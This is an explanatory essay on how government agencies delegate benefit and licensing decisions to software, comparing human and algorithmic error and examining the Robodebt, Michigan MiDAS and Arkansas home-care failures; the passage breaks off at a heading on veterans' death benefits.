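# Delegating administrative adjudication to algorithms: reversibility, cybersecurity and the limits of human oversight

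## Administrative adjudication and the software used in it

Administrative adjudication is the process by which a government agency decides individual cases. An official applies a statute or regulation to one person or firm, and grants a benefit, refuses a visa, renews a licence or imposes a fine. Rulemaking, by contrast, is when the agency writes a general rule for everyone in the same position. The adjudicator, the official who decides the case, may be a claims examiner or an administrative law judge, who holds hearings but works for the agency rather than the courts. The US Social Security Administration alone processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*.

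Besides storing case files, software now finds evidence, ranks applicants and writes documents, and in some places it has decided cases outright. Delegation here means letting software settle all or part of a case, even if the law still names a human as the decider. Whether an agency can delegate safely depends a good deal on which part of the case it hands over.

### One disability claim, from application to court

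Suppose a warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies to Social Security for disability benefits. Two programmes might pay her, one from 1956 for people with a sufficient work record and one from 1972 for people in financial need. Both apply the same medical test and pay only for total disability, according to the National Academies' *Disability Adjudication Policy* (2026). A local field office takes her application and checks the non-medical conditions. Her state's Disability Determination Services then collects the medical evidence and makes the first decision.

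Collecting medical records for Social Security disability claims used to mean long waits for hospitals to reply. Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, quotes an agency official who says retrieval over a health-data network takes seconds or minutes. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026) reported from the agency's figures that first decisions still took 185 days on average in autumn 2026, 24 days less than a year earlier. At the end of September, 911,000 first-time claims were waiting.

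Notice is the duty to tell a person what the agency has decided, or plans to decide, in time for her to respond. Reasons are the grounds for the decision, stated so that she, the public and a court can understand and test them. Without reasons she can still appeal, but she has to guess what to argue against. How full the reasons need to be depends partly on who won. In October 2026, El Cronista reported, Social Security began sending some successful claimants a single shorter notice that gives the date the disability began and the reason for the finding, and leaves the detail to a worksheet in the electronic file. A denial that brief would be harder to defend, because a claimant who has won everything has little to contest.

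If her claim is denied, she has 60 days to ask for reconsideration, in which the state service decides the claim again. Legal Aid DC's *How to Appeal a Denial of Social Security Benefits* lists three further stages. The first is a hearing, where she can present her case and answer the evidence before an administrative law judge with the power to decide. The judge must have had no part in the earlier decisions, according to the Social Security Administration's *Disagree with Your Disability Decision?* (2021). The second is a review by the agency's Appeals Council, which can decide the case itself or return it to the judge. The third is a lawsuit in a federal district court.

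In that last stage, judicial review, a court outside the agency checks whether the agency followed the law and had enough support for its conclusion. Federal courts approve benefits in about 1 percent of the cases they receive and send most of them back to the agency, according to AARP, the organisation for older Americans. So even when a claimant wins in court, the same agency usually decides her case again, perhaps with the same software. Few people reach court quickly, as 358,000 disability hearings were pending in autumn 2026, up from about 281,000 a year before.

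American lawyers call these protections "due process", which a summary in The Living Library explains as notice of a decision and a chance to object to it. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the procedure the Constitution requires depends on the risk involved. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) apply this principle to software in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*.

### Who or what sets the standard?

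People use "AI" and "algorithm" for very different kinds of program. For adjudication, the useful distinction among these programs is who or what sets the standard each one applies to a case.

In a rule-based system, called an expert system in older writing, programmers write if-then rules that are supposed to match the law. For example, if a veteran served in the Navy, and the ship came within 12 nautical miles of certain areas on certain dates, then the law presumes a link between service and illness. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a scholar of administrative law, pointed out in "Machines as Bureaucrats", an essay for The Regulatory Review, that such a program could replay the exact sequence of rules behind a judgment. Anyone who doubts the result can compare the rules with the statute.

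A machine-learning model gets its standard from past data. People still make important choices about which cases the model learns from and which outcome it should predict, but the fitting process, rather than a person, determines how much each answer on a form counts. For example, Social Security's Quick Disability Determinations model bases its scores on application forms that millions of earlier applicants completed, according to the Social Security Administration's (2024) inventory of its AI tools.

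Language models are machine-learning models that read and write text, and agencies can use them to summarise files or draft questions and decisions. The standard a language model applies comes partly from the instructions and regulation that officials give it, and partly from what it learned from its training text. An agency can therefore know exactly what it told the model to apply without knowing how the model will interpret those instructions in a hard case.

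In a self-modifying system, the standard changes while the system is in use, through retraining, automatic adjustment or the rewriting of its own code. Cuéllar's example, in The Regulatory Review's *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, is a programme that freezes the assets of organisations above a threshold of suspicion fixed in statute. If an algorithm keeps redefining that threshold as new information arrives, the programme applies a different standard, even if its official justification stays the same. Social Security's Quick Disability Determinations model is a milder case. The agency routinely refines it to reflect recent applicants, so the same form might score differently in different years. People decide when to retrain the model, but the new data changes the standard. In an ordinary software update, by contrast, a programmer may write a new rule and a supervisor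 approve it, in which case people have changed the standard and can say how.

Tools often combine these kinds of software. A program may use machine learning to find a date in a scanned record, then apply a written rule to decide what follows from that date.

### Degrees of delegation

Software of the same kind can handle more or less of a case. A decision-support tool summarises, scores, recommends or drafts, while an official formally decides. End-to-end automation takes a case from application to decision letter with no official involved. Martin and colleagues, writing about unemployment insurance, rank nine uses by their probable influence on the outcome, from assembling documents into one file to full automatic adjudication. They argue that risk may vary more within one field, such as benefits, than between fields, and that a rule treating every use of AI in benefits as dangerous will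 therefore not work as intended.

Retrieving evidence is the most modest degree of automation, and agencies have good reason to start there. Paul Shute, who used to direct benefits automation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), told The War Horse that work around the evidence took up about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending, and that the decision itself was among the quickest parts. VA's main tool, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's records for the facts needed for a claim.

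The same tool also produces a summary of the evidence for the official who rates the disability. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) explains that staff must still search for evidence themselves, because the system does not check every source of medical information. If the software misses a record, that record will not count unless the official finds it, so even a retrieval tool can affect whether a claim succeeds.

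VA insists that the tool does not decide claims. PsychArmor's *VSO Toolkit FAQ* (2022) tells veterans' representatives that it is not end-to-end automation and that claims processors keep full discretion. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told a House committee in spring 2026 that it "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. But she also described screens that tell the employee "this piece has been satisfied", which is a finding on one element of the claim. If every element shows as satisfied, the employee has little left to decide, although they are free to disagree.

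Scoring puts cases in order. The Quick Disability Determinations model picks out applications where an award is highly likely and the medical evidence is readily available, and the agency handles those first. Applications with low scores stay in the ordinary queue. Scores can also be used to select claims for review. In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that does this for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. Staff make every decision on the selected cases, but the department keeps some of the selection criteria confidential, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, says only 21 percent of reviews find a payment error, which would mean that most of the people under review have done nothing wrong.

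A recommending tool proposes an outcome. Law Week Colorado's *AI at the VA* describes tools inside VA's digital claims system that review records, extract data and generate decision recommendations. The article relies on a veterans' lawyer who thinks the department uses too much automation, and its description seems to conflict with VA's own. Both could be accurate, since the claims system contains more than one tool.

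When an agency uses software to draft documents, it delegates the wording as well. VA listed an automated memo on toxic exposure among its active uses of AI in March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). The memo is one document in the file and does not decide the claim. At Social Security, the adjudicator writes and the software checks. Its Insight tool alerts hearing-level staff to possible quality problems in disability decisions. Another tool, IMAGEN, searches medical records, and an upgrade to it is meant to flag weak points in the written rationale. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* lists that upgrade as active, at a cost of about $2 million.

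End-to-end automation is rarer in American benefits work. Its best-known example, Michigan's unemployment system, falsely accused thousands of people of fraud, and Martin and colleagues report that some faced fines as high as $100,000. Automation works better in simple cases. Estonians, for example, can file their taxes without dealing with an official because the state's linked databases already hold the information the form requires.

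### How widely agencies use these tools

The broadest American count is the 2025 inventory that the White House's Office of Management and Budget published in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of these were in operation or on trial. The inventory totals imply growth of 105 percent, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent because it starts from a higher total for 2024. Agencies have also become better at reporting their own uses, which makes the growth in actual use harder to measure. The Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the rise probably reflected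 both better reporting and new tools, as well as NASA, whose list had grown to 425 entries.

Only a fraction of these uses affect individual cases. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects, and VA accounted for 215 of those. Many are clinical or technical. Of VA's 367 total uses, 28 concerned benefits processing, and most of those were not yet in operation. Social Security reported 17 uses in service delivery and benefits processing, about half its list. The agency's website now calls all of this "super intelligence" and says the agency has used it for more than 20 years (*Super intelligence at Social Security*). Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages their risks.

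### Cuéllar's argument

Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, called reliance on computer programs to make government decisions "cyberdelegation". He discussed it in a book chapter, *Cyberdelegation and the Administrative State*, and in four short essays published by The Regulatory Review in December 2016 as *Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative State*. He expected automation to bring gains, including more consistent decisions and better use of data. *Robo-Bureaucrats* (Bailey, 2016) adds from the chapter that machines might cost less and screen out some human bias. Cuéllar worried that the change could begin with harmless decision support for judges hearing disability claims, and that the programs could then move up the hierarchy until they displaced supervisors and even heads of agencies.

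He set out four challenges in The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks*. The first is choosing what a program should maximise. People who agree on a broad goal often disagree once they have to spell it out. Everyone wants accurate disability decisions, for instance, but someone must still decide how many wrongful awards are worth accepting to avoid one wrongful denial. An official can leave that vague, but software will apply some answer even if nobody chose it.

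Replacing human judgment may also remove things worth keeping. People give more weight to one person's story than to statistics, and psychologists often call this a bias. Cuéllar thinks it might be linked to empathy and to the ability to explain a decision to the public. One objection is that it also favours claimants who tell their stories well. He partly concedes this by saying that the value of a mental shortcut depends on the goal.

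His third challenge is security. Nobody has a good way to quantify the risk of attack, so an agency may leave it out when adding up costs and savings. Bailey notes that an intruder in a program that can issue orders and impose fines could do far more harm than one who steals files.

The last challenge concerns public deliberation. Democratic government involves officials giving reasons that other people can accept or reject. Cuéllar exempts decisions that follow fairly simple rules, because a program can explain those. His example of a harder case is a system that allocates scarce inspectors among plants handling imported food but cannot explain its allocations to importers or consumers. It also becomes less clear who is responsible, because the agency's leaders can blame the software and its designers.

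Cuéllar thinks an agency mostly cannot switch the software off and go back, which makes these problems urgent. Cuéllar attributes this to path dependence, in which an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt and so persists even when it is no longer the best. Infrastructure is expensive to replace, and people get used to deciding in a particular way. Agencies can also lose expertise. At first the program and the experienced examiner complement each other, but later the program may replace the examiner. The agency then stops training new examiners, and their knowledge becomes very hard to recover. According to Bailey, the chapter adds a political reason, which is that organised interests come to defend whatever system is in place.

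The argument depends heavily on this claim. If reversal is easy, an agency can try a tool, withdraw it if it fails, and learn about the four challenges along the way. Cuéllar recommends experiments that keep humans involved, but these make sense only if the agency can still end them.

Path dependence also makes the current system hard to change. Martin and colleagues warn that heavy safeguards on low-risk tools would entrench a manual process that is already slow and often produces wrong decisions. Cuéllar seems to share some of their concern. In 2023 he and three of them signed a letter to the Office of Management and Budget, and their paper cites the letter on the poor state of existing adjudication.

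## The case for delegation: how often human adjudicators err

If the manual process is as slow and unreliable as Martin and colleagues say, software may not have to be very good to improve on it. So officials' error rate matters, but agencies measure it less well than one might expect.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) put incorrect denials of food stamps at 44 percent and error rates in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system at 20 to 40 percent. They also report that, as of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for an appeal to end, and an estimated 7 percent died before it did. These figures are all bad, but none of them is the percentage of people who received a wrong decision.

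### What the error rates measure

Food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), help poor households buy food. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* covers cases where a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. Errors include wrong decisions, late or unclear notices, and mishandled procedures. In fiscal year 2023, 44.5 percent of cases had at least one of these errors, and the decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent.

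That is still about one case in six, and the procedural faults can also do harm. In 7 percent of cases the state sent no notice at all, so a family might learn at the supermarket checkout that its benefits had stopped. CLASP (2023), an anti-poverty group, criticises the measure for mixing in procedural faults and omitting how much money wrongly refused households lost. For households that do receive benefits, USDA (2026) reported a payment error rate of 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, above Congress's threshold of 6 percent.

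The combined rate for refusals also varied between states in fiscal year 2024, from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). Carelessness among caseworkers probably can't explain a gap that wide. For example, if a state's standard letter omits a required sentence, every copy sent is defective, however careful the staff are.

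The workers' compensation figure concerns federal employees injured at work and comes from *Federal Workers' Compensation*, a 2008 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Programme officials had reviewed six district offices in fiscal year 2006. In five of them, more than 20 percent of payments were inaccurate or lacked documents to support the amount, and one office reached 43 percent. These were mostly mistakes about how much to pay someone, not whether the person qualified. An initial payment of the right amount could also count as an error if nobody had certified it properly.

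An earlier report, GAO's *Office of Workers' Compensation Programs* (2002), comes closer to measuring wrong decisions. It found that one in four appealed decisions was reversed or sent back because of problems with, or questions about, the original. The rate across all decisions was probably lower, because people mostly appeal when they think the agency got it wrong. The federal payment-integrity page *Office of Workers' Compensation* reports 97.2 percent payment accuracy for the programme in fiscal year 2025, but that rate describes money paid out and may not include workers whose claims the office wrongly refused.

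For the figures on veterans' delays, Magesh and colleagues cite Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), a study of the Board of Veterans' Appeals that deals more with error than with delay. A review team at the board checked draft decisions and wrote to the judge about any legal mistake so that it could be corrected before the decision was issued. Using data on nearly 600,000 cases, Ho and colleagues found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They think the board's accuracy target made the reviews less effective, because a reviewer who flags fewer mistakes raises the accuracy score. One of the researchers, David Ames, had been chief of VA's Office of Quality Review, according to Medical Xpress (2019).

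GAO has since found that the board still hasn't fully assessed what causes its common errors. The law firm CCK Law reports that the board has also missed its time targets. It also reports that veterans' supplemental claims grew from 50,102 in fiscal year 2019 to 685,669 in 2025. About half of these claims win the veteran something, but not every win means the earlier decision was wrong, because a supplemental claim brings new evidence and the first decision may have been right on the evidence available at the time.

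Officials appear to get a substantial minority of cases wrong, perhaps one in six food-stamp refusals, and nobody seems to have a comparable figure for most other programmes. An agency would need to measure how often its own staff err before it could tell whether software does better.

### Differences between adjudicators

Magesh and colleagues call a system "benefits roulette" when the outcome may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. Researchers usually study this through grant rates, because agencies rarely give them more detailed data. Suppose two officials are randomly assigned similar cases, and one grants 70 percent while the other grants 40 percent. If both had decided the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed on at least 30. In each of those disagreements, one official is wrong unless the law allows either answer, but we can't tell which one from the grant rates.

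Magesh and colleagues had better data from Colorado, where they gave the same unemployment insurance claims to several adjudicators. They expected the eight participants to differ so much that they compared each person's work with and without an AI tool, instead of comparing one group with another. On average, the tool didn't improve speed or quality, though it may have narrowed the differences between participants.

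Human adjudicators err partly because they have so much law to learn. Colorado's code section on labour and employment is nearly 400,000 words long, and one California adjudicator still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. An agency can't quickly produce many adjudicators with that much experience. When claims surged during the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90 percent to 52 percent. Software can take on extra cases much faster than a new examiner can learn the job, which may be the best practical argument for using it.

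An algorithm can also apply the same rule to everyone, although a language model may respond differently to two files that differ only in wording. But consistency alone has limited value, since a program that refused every claim would also be consistent.

Some human error also comes from the way agencies manage people. GAO found in 2008 that none of the 21 performance goals for workers' compensation offices concerned preventing or detecting improper payments, while eleven were about accepting claims and processing benefits quickly. Staff said they concentrated on whatever managers tracked. An agency with those priorities might well buy software designed around the same goals, and Magesh and colleagues report that vendors' demonstrations dealt almost entirely with processing speed.

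### Coglianese: software can meet the law's demands

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Cary Coglianese argues that American administrative law could accommodate machine learning with little change. Officials must give reasons for their decisions, and they may be unable to explain a particular result from a machine-learning model, but Coglianese replies that the law has never required complete transparency. An agency that fines a food processor for storing food too warm must show that its thermometer is accurate, but it need not explain how a thermometer works. He thinks an agency could similarly describe the type of model and its objective, then show that the model meets that objective at least as well as the current process.

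The comparison works less well for disability claims. Anyone can check a thermometer against melting ice, but no similar reference point exists for whether a damaged spine prevents someone from working. The agency would probably test the model against its officials' decisions. If one in six of those is wrong, a model that always agrees with the officials is also wrong one time in six, and a model that avoids their errors will look less accurate. A better test would be to have several careful examiners decide a sample of cases afresh, though this would be slow and expensive.

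Coglianese also relies on courts deferring to agencies on technical matters. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that the Supreme Court has since turned against deference to agencies' readings of their own statutes. A disability model makes a prediction, which judges tend to leave to experts, but it also builds in an interpretation of the statutory term "disability", which courts may now examine more closely.

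Coglianese argues more broadly that software might serve two of the law's purposes, expert judgment and democratic accountability, better than officials do. He thinks a more accurate decision is a more expert one, and cites VA's use of a model to predict which veterans are at high risk of suicide, a task at which one VA psychiatrist called trained experts "no good". On accountability, he argues that thousands of officials can shirk or drift away from what the legislature wanted, while a program that people have designed and audited properly does not.

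A machine-learning model also needs a goal precise enough to express mathematically. Cuéllar treated this as a danger, but Coglianese sees it as an advantage because it could push legislators to be clearer about what they want. He is right that an explicit trade-off between wrongful awards and wrongful denials is easier to criticise than a hidden one. But this only helps if the agency publishes the trade-off and chooses it itself, rather than leaving the choice to a contractor.

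### Calo and Citron: why agencies have power at all

Even an accurate system might weaken an agency's claim to decide. Calo and Citron (2021) point out in *The Automated Administrative State* that the US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, not to agencies. The usual justification for agencies is that the world is complicated and they can build expertise and respond flexibly in ways a legislature can't. If an agency hands its decisions to software that its staff don't understand, it gives up the expertise and flexibility that justified its power.

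Their main example is home care in Arkansas. Until 2016 a nurse visited disabled residents to assess how much help they needed. The state then replaced the nurse's assessment with an algorithm, which reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people went for hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine. In federal court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked and often lacked the expertise to detect its errors. The court ordered the state to stop using the algorithm.

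Calo and Citron want agencies to choose technology that adds to their own expertise, and would presumably welcome software that helped a nurse assess a patient. They disagree with Coglianese about what expertise is. He thinks it lies largely in getting the right results, while they think it also includes having people who understand the subject and can adapt to an unusual case.

The Arkansas case doesn't settle this, because the algorithm there failed by both standards. A harder case would be a system that makes half as many mistakes as the staff but that nobody at the agency understands. Most claimants would be better off with it, at least for a while. But when the law changed, or a new kind of injury appeared, the agency might not notice that the system had stopped working. Employing experts doesn't guarantee expert decisions, though. The veterans' board had plenty of them, and its reviews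 still didn't reduce reversals.

### Ten thousand scattered errors or one faulty rule

Officials and software can differ in another way that average accuracy does not show. Suppose an agency's 500 officials each decide 200 claims a year and get 10 percent of them wrong, independently of one another. Together they make about 10,000 errors in 100,000 decisions. If the agency replaces them with a single system that is wrong 5 percent of the time, the number of errors falls to 5,000, and the average claimant is half as likely to receive a wrong decision.

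Suppose that half of those errors come from one faulty rule, which misreads the income of people who work irregular shifts. The rule gives the wrong answer for 2,500 of the 5,000 shift workers among the claimants. The other 2,500 errors fall among the remaining 95,000 claimants. For most people the risk of a wrong decision has dropped from 10 percent to about 2.6 percent, but for shift workers it has risen to 50 percent. Under the old system, about 500 shift workers would have received a wrong decision, and if the officials erred independently, the number would almost never have exceeded 600.

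Errors are correlated when one fault makes many decisions wrong in the same way. Michigan's more than 20,000 false fraud accusations and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts from averaged income, show how large the effect can be. The harm is worse when it falls on one group. A shift worker wrongly refused benefits may have a colleague who was paid and can lend her money or explain how to appeal, but such help is scarcer if half the workforce loses its benefits in the same month.

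Correlated error does have one big advantage in that an agency can correct it in one step. Caputo observes that people can sometimes fix a known problem in an algorithm in a way that might not be possible with humans. Rewriting the income rule would protect every future shift worker at once. To remove the officials' 10,000 errors, the agency would have to find out what each of 500 people was doing wrong and persuade them to change, which the experience of the veterans' board suggests is difficult.

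But someone has to find the fault first. Each shift worker sees only her own refusal, and if she appeals and wins, the agency may correct her case and leave the rule alone. The pattern shows up only if someone compares shift workers with everyone else, which requires the agency to record who works shifts. If the agency finds it after three months, the fault will have harmed about 625 people. After four years, it will have harmed 10,000, as many as the officials wronged in a year, and all of them shift workers.

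Fixing the rule also doesn't correct past cases, which the agency must reopen one at a time or in bulk. Repairs can be expensive or incomplete. Calo and Citron report that agencies have spent millions buying automated systems and millions more fixing the problems those systems created. They also found New York officials still using the algorithm that had failed in Arkansas.

Real officials are less independent than the ones in the example. They share manuals, training and form letters, so they can all make the same mistake, and Georgia's error rate may reflect this. Still, an official can notice that a rule makes no sense for the person in front of her and ask a supervisor about it.

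Cuéllar suggests that attention to one person's story may be worth keeping, even if it departs from textbook rationality. One reason to take this seriously is that such attention can also detect errors. A nurse who visited the Arkansas amputee would have seen at once why he had no foot problems. But it favours people who tell their stories well, which may be one source of benefits roulette. Coglianese, though optimistic, also worries about losing empathy. He wants people to keep the chance to deal with a human and have their difficulties acknowledged, but he warns against overstating how much empathy bureaucracies show now.

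### A working definition of "safe"

No process for deciding 100,000 claims will be free of mistakes, so the sensible comparison is with the officials who would otherwise decide. Whether it is safe to delegate a task to software then depends on five things:

- Accuracy: how often the result is wrong, counting wrongful denials as well as wrongful awards.
- Spread of errors: whether the mistakes are scattered or fall heavily on one group.
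- Ease of detection: how soon the agency, a claimant or a court would notice a fault.
- Ease of correction: whether the agency can stop the fault, reopen past cases and, if necessary, decide claims without the system.
- Ability to explain: whether the person affected can learn the grounds for the decision well enough to contest it.

A system can do worse than officials in one respect and still be safe overall. If its errors tend to be correlated, for instance, fast detection and easy correction may make up for that. But high accuracy is a poor substitute for detection, because an agency that can't find its system's errors doesn't know how accurate the system is.

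## Rule-based systems: turning a statute into code

Legislators write statutes for people to read, so someone has to turn them into instructions that a computer can follow. This translation can introduce errors even in rule-based software, which ought to be the easiest kind to make safe because anyone who doubts a decision can compare the program's rules with the statute. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers routinely change the law when they translate it, often without meaning to. An American agency must normally publish a draft of a new general rule and invite comments. If the rule changes while a programmer is coding it, nobody outside the project gets a chance to object, and the agency itself may not know.

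### From statute to letter in five steps

Before programmers can code a statute, someone must decide what it means. When Citron wrote, unemployed adults without children could receive food stamps for only three months. The limit had six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions, which referred to still others. A team automating it might ask experienced caseworkers how they apply it. But Evelyn Brodkin, who has studied front-line welfare offices, found that staff may make their own policy when the official policy is ambiguous or contradicts itself. Coding their practice could therefore turn one office's habit into the rule for a whole state. The programmers might instead interpret the statute themselves, although few people understand both software and benefits law. Consultants who reviewed Colorado's benefits system in 2005 blamed some of its incorrect rules on programmers who had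 misread the policy.

The team then writes its interpretation as if-then rules. Programmers store these in "decision tables", which a separate program, the rules engine, works through. Each condition has to be either true or false. The basic food-stamp limit is easy to write: if a person is unemployed, has no children and has received food stamps for three months, then stop the benefit. The exceptions take far more work, and Citron suspects that programmers might leave them out. If they left out an exception for people who are too ill to work, those people would lose their food stamps even though the legislature had not changed the law. The difficulty of coding can also change policy before anyone writes code. In Massachusetts, according to a legal-services worker whom Citron cites, IT specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

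Every legal term in the rules also needs a matching field in a database or on a form. In 2005 Florida's online benefits form asked applicants to choose their status from a menu. The menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such relatives to claim. The online form was the only way to apply, and staff could not overrule it, so a grandmother raising her grandchild could not submit a claim, and so received no decision. Florida agreed to fix the form after a lawsuit.

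Some records the program needs will be missing, out of date or contradictory. It can then stop, pass the case to a person or assume an answer. If it reads a blank box for hours worked as zero, someone who skipped the question looks unemployed, and her three months start to run. This default shifts the burden of proof from the agency to the claimant, though the programmer may have thought of it as a technical choice.

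Finally, the program fills in a letter. The letter can include reasons only if the program has recorded the facts and rules behind each step, and Citron found that the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no such record. Calo and Citron recount that Colorado's system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public consultation. It ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. A patient who is told only that her coverage has ended has no way of knowing that the limit had no legal basis.

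Citron also writes that programmers "inevitably" alter the rules they code, but her evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Her examples are mostly systems that failed, so they show how translation goes wrong but not how often. Caseworkers forget exceptions too, and one of the scholars she cites worried that they would forget the exceptions to the three-month limit. A program with all the exceptions coded correctly would apply the ones a tired official might miss.

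### Robodebt: a year's pay and a fortnight's benefit

Australia's Social Security Act bases a person's benefit on her income in each fortnight. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income people had reported with what their employers had told the tax office, to find those who had reported too little. The employers' figures often covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided the year's pay equally among 26 fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked her to show that she had reported correctly, and demanded the money back if she could not.

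In an example with invented figures and simplified benefit rules, a fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the next 13. She claims benefit only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports no income. The full benefit is A$700 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in that fortnight. The software spreads her annual pay of A$26,000 evenly over the year, so it records her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight.

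| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$700 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$700 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$300 | A$300 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$400 |

Over the 13 fortnights without work, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,200. She owes nothing, but the scheme could add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the demand to A$5,720. If the averages were right, she would also have been entitled to A$300 in every fortnight she worked, but the scheme identified only debts to the government.

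The software's arithmetic was correct, but it calculated a twenty-sixth of a year's income, whereas the statute asks for income in a particular fortnight. The two are equal for someone who earns a steady salary all year, but such a person has less reason to claim benefits. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the method suited students particularly badly because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

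The fruit picker might avoid a false debt if her employer had reported the exact dates she worked, since the software often averaged pay over the period the employer gave. But employers only had to specify the financial year, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). She might also produce her payslips, though the scheme went back about five years and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Even an honest reply could hurt her, because the first letter asked people to check their employer's name and total pay online. She did earn A$26,000, so she might well confirm it, and the software would then spread it across the year.

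Many people never replied to the department's letters. In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent made contact, perhaps partly because the department used old addresses. It also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The notices that eventually demanded money did not explain how the department had calculated the debt.

For years before Robodebt, the department compared the same records and used the discrepancies to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to investigate. The officer could ask an employer what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had averaged people's income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.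 The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt only partly fits Citron's account of accidental change, because some officials knew that the rule departed from the statute. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that new legislation would be needed. The proposal sent to cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely said that income would be assessed in the same way as before. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that in 2017 a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.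 It called both cases serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people it had investigated.

The department also applied the false rule without software. In 2015, staff running a manual version relied on the same annual figures when people failed to respond. Automation increased the volume of cases and removed the officer who might have telephoned the employer.

The scheme also gives reason to doubt that people can check a rule-based system against the law. The Ombudsman checked the business rules in 2017, with "a good deal of input" from the department's employees, and concluded that they accurately captured the legal requirements. Members of an appeals tribunal correctly set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department complied in each case but kept averaging in others, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The scheme's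 legal basis collapsed only in 2019, after two people went to the Federal Court and the government's own Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt.

Readable rules are a safeguard only if the reader knows the law, receives honest information and has the power to stop the program. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules might have ended Robodebt early, because an expert in social security who saw annual pay divided by 26 would probably have objected within minutes.

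### Michigan's definition of fraud and Arkansas's foot problems

Michigan's unemployment agency made almost the same mistake with its MiDAS system, introduced in 2013. The system spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so anyone who truthfully reported a week without pay could appear to be lying. The agency went further than Australia by labelling these discrepancies as fraud.

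Fraud requires intent, which an agency's database does not record. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) explains that MiDAS relied instead on a questionnaire, which it posted to the person's online account with ten days to reply. If the person did not reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, the system recorded fraud. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so many of the people concerned had stopped claiming and had no reason to look at their accounts. The agency did not write, email or telephone to tell them about the questionnaire.

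The agency used MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud in under two years, and a later state review of about 22,000 of the findings concluded that 93 percent involved no fraud. The mismatches in the data may often have been real and might have justified a letter of inquiry or sometimes a request for repayment, but the program could not distinguish a mistake from a lie. Administrative judges had been throwing out cases well before the agency stopped in 2015, and one wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter".

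In Arkansas, the failure occurred when someone translated a disabled person's needs into answers on a form. The amputee lost some of his home care because his form said "no foot problems", which may have been literally true because the foot was missing. The question presumably works well for patients with ulcers or infections, but whoever wrote it seems not to have considered patients without feet. Calo and Citron report that the people who had designed and sold the system were no more able or willing to explain it in court than the state's officials were.

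### The 2026 review of veterans' death benefits

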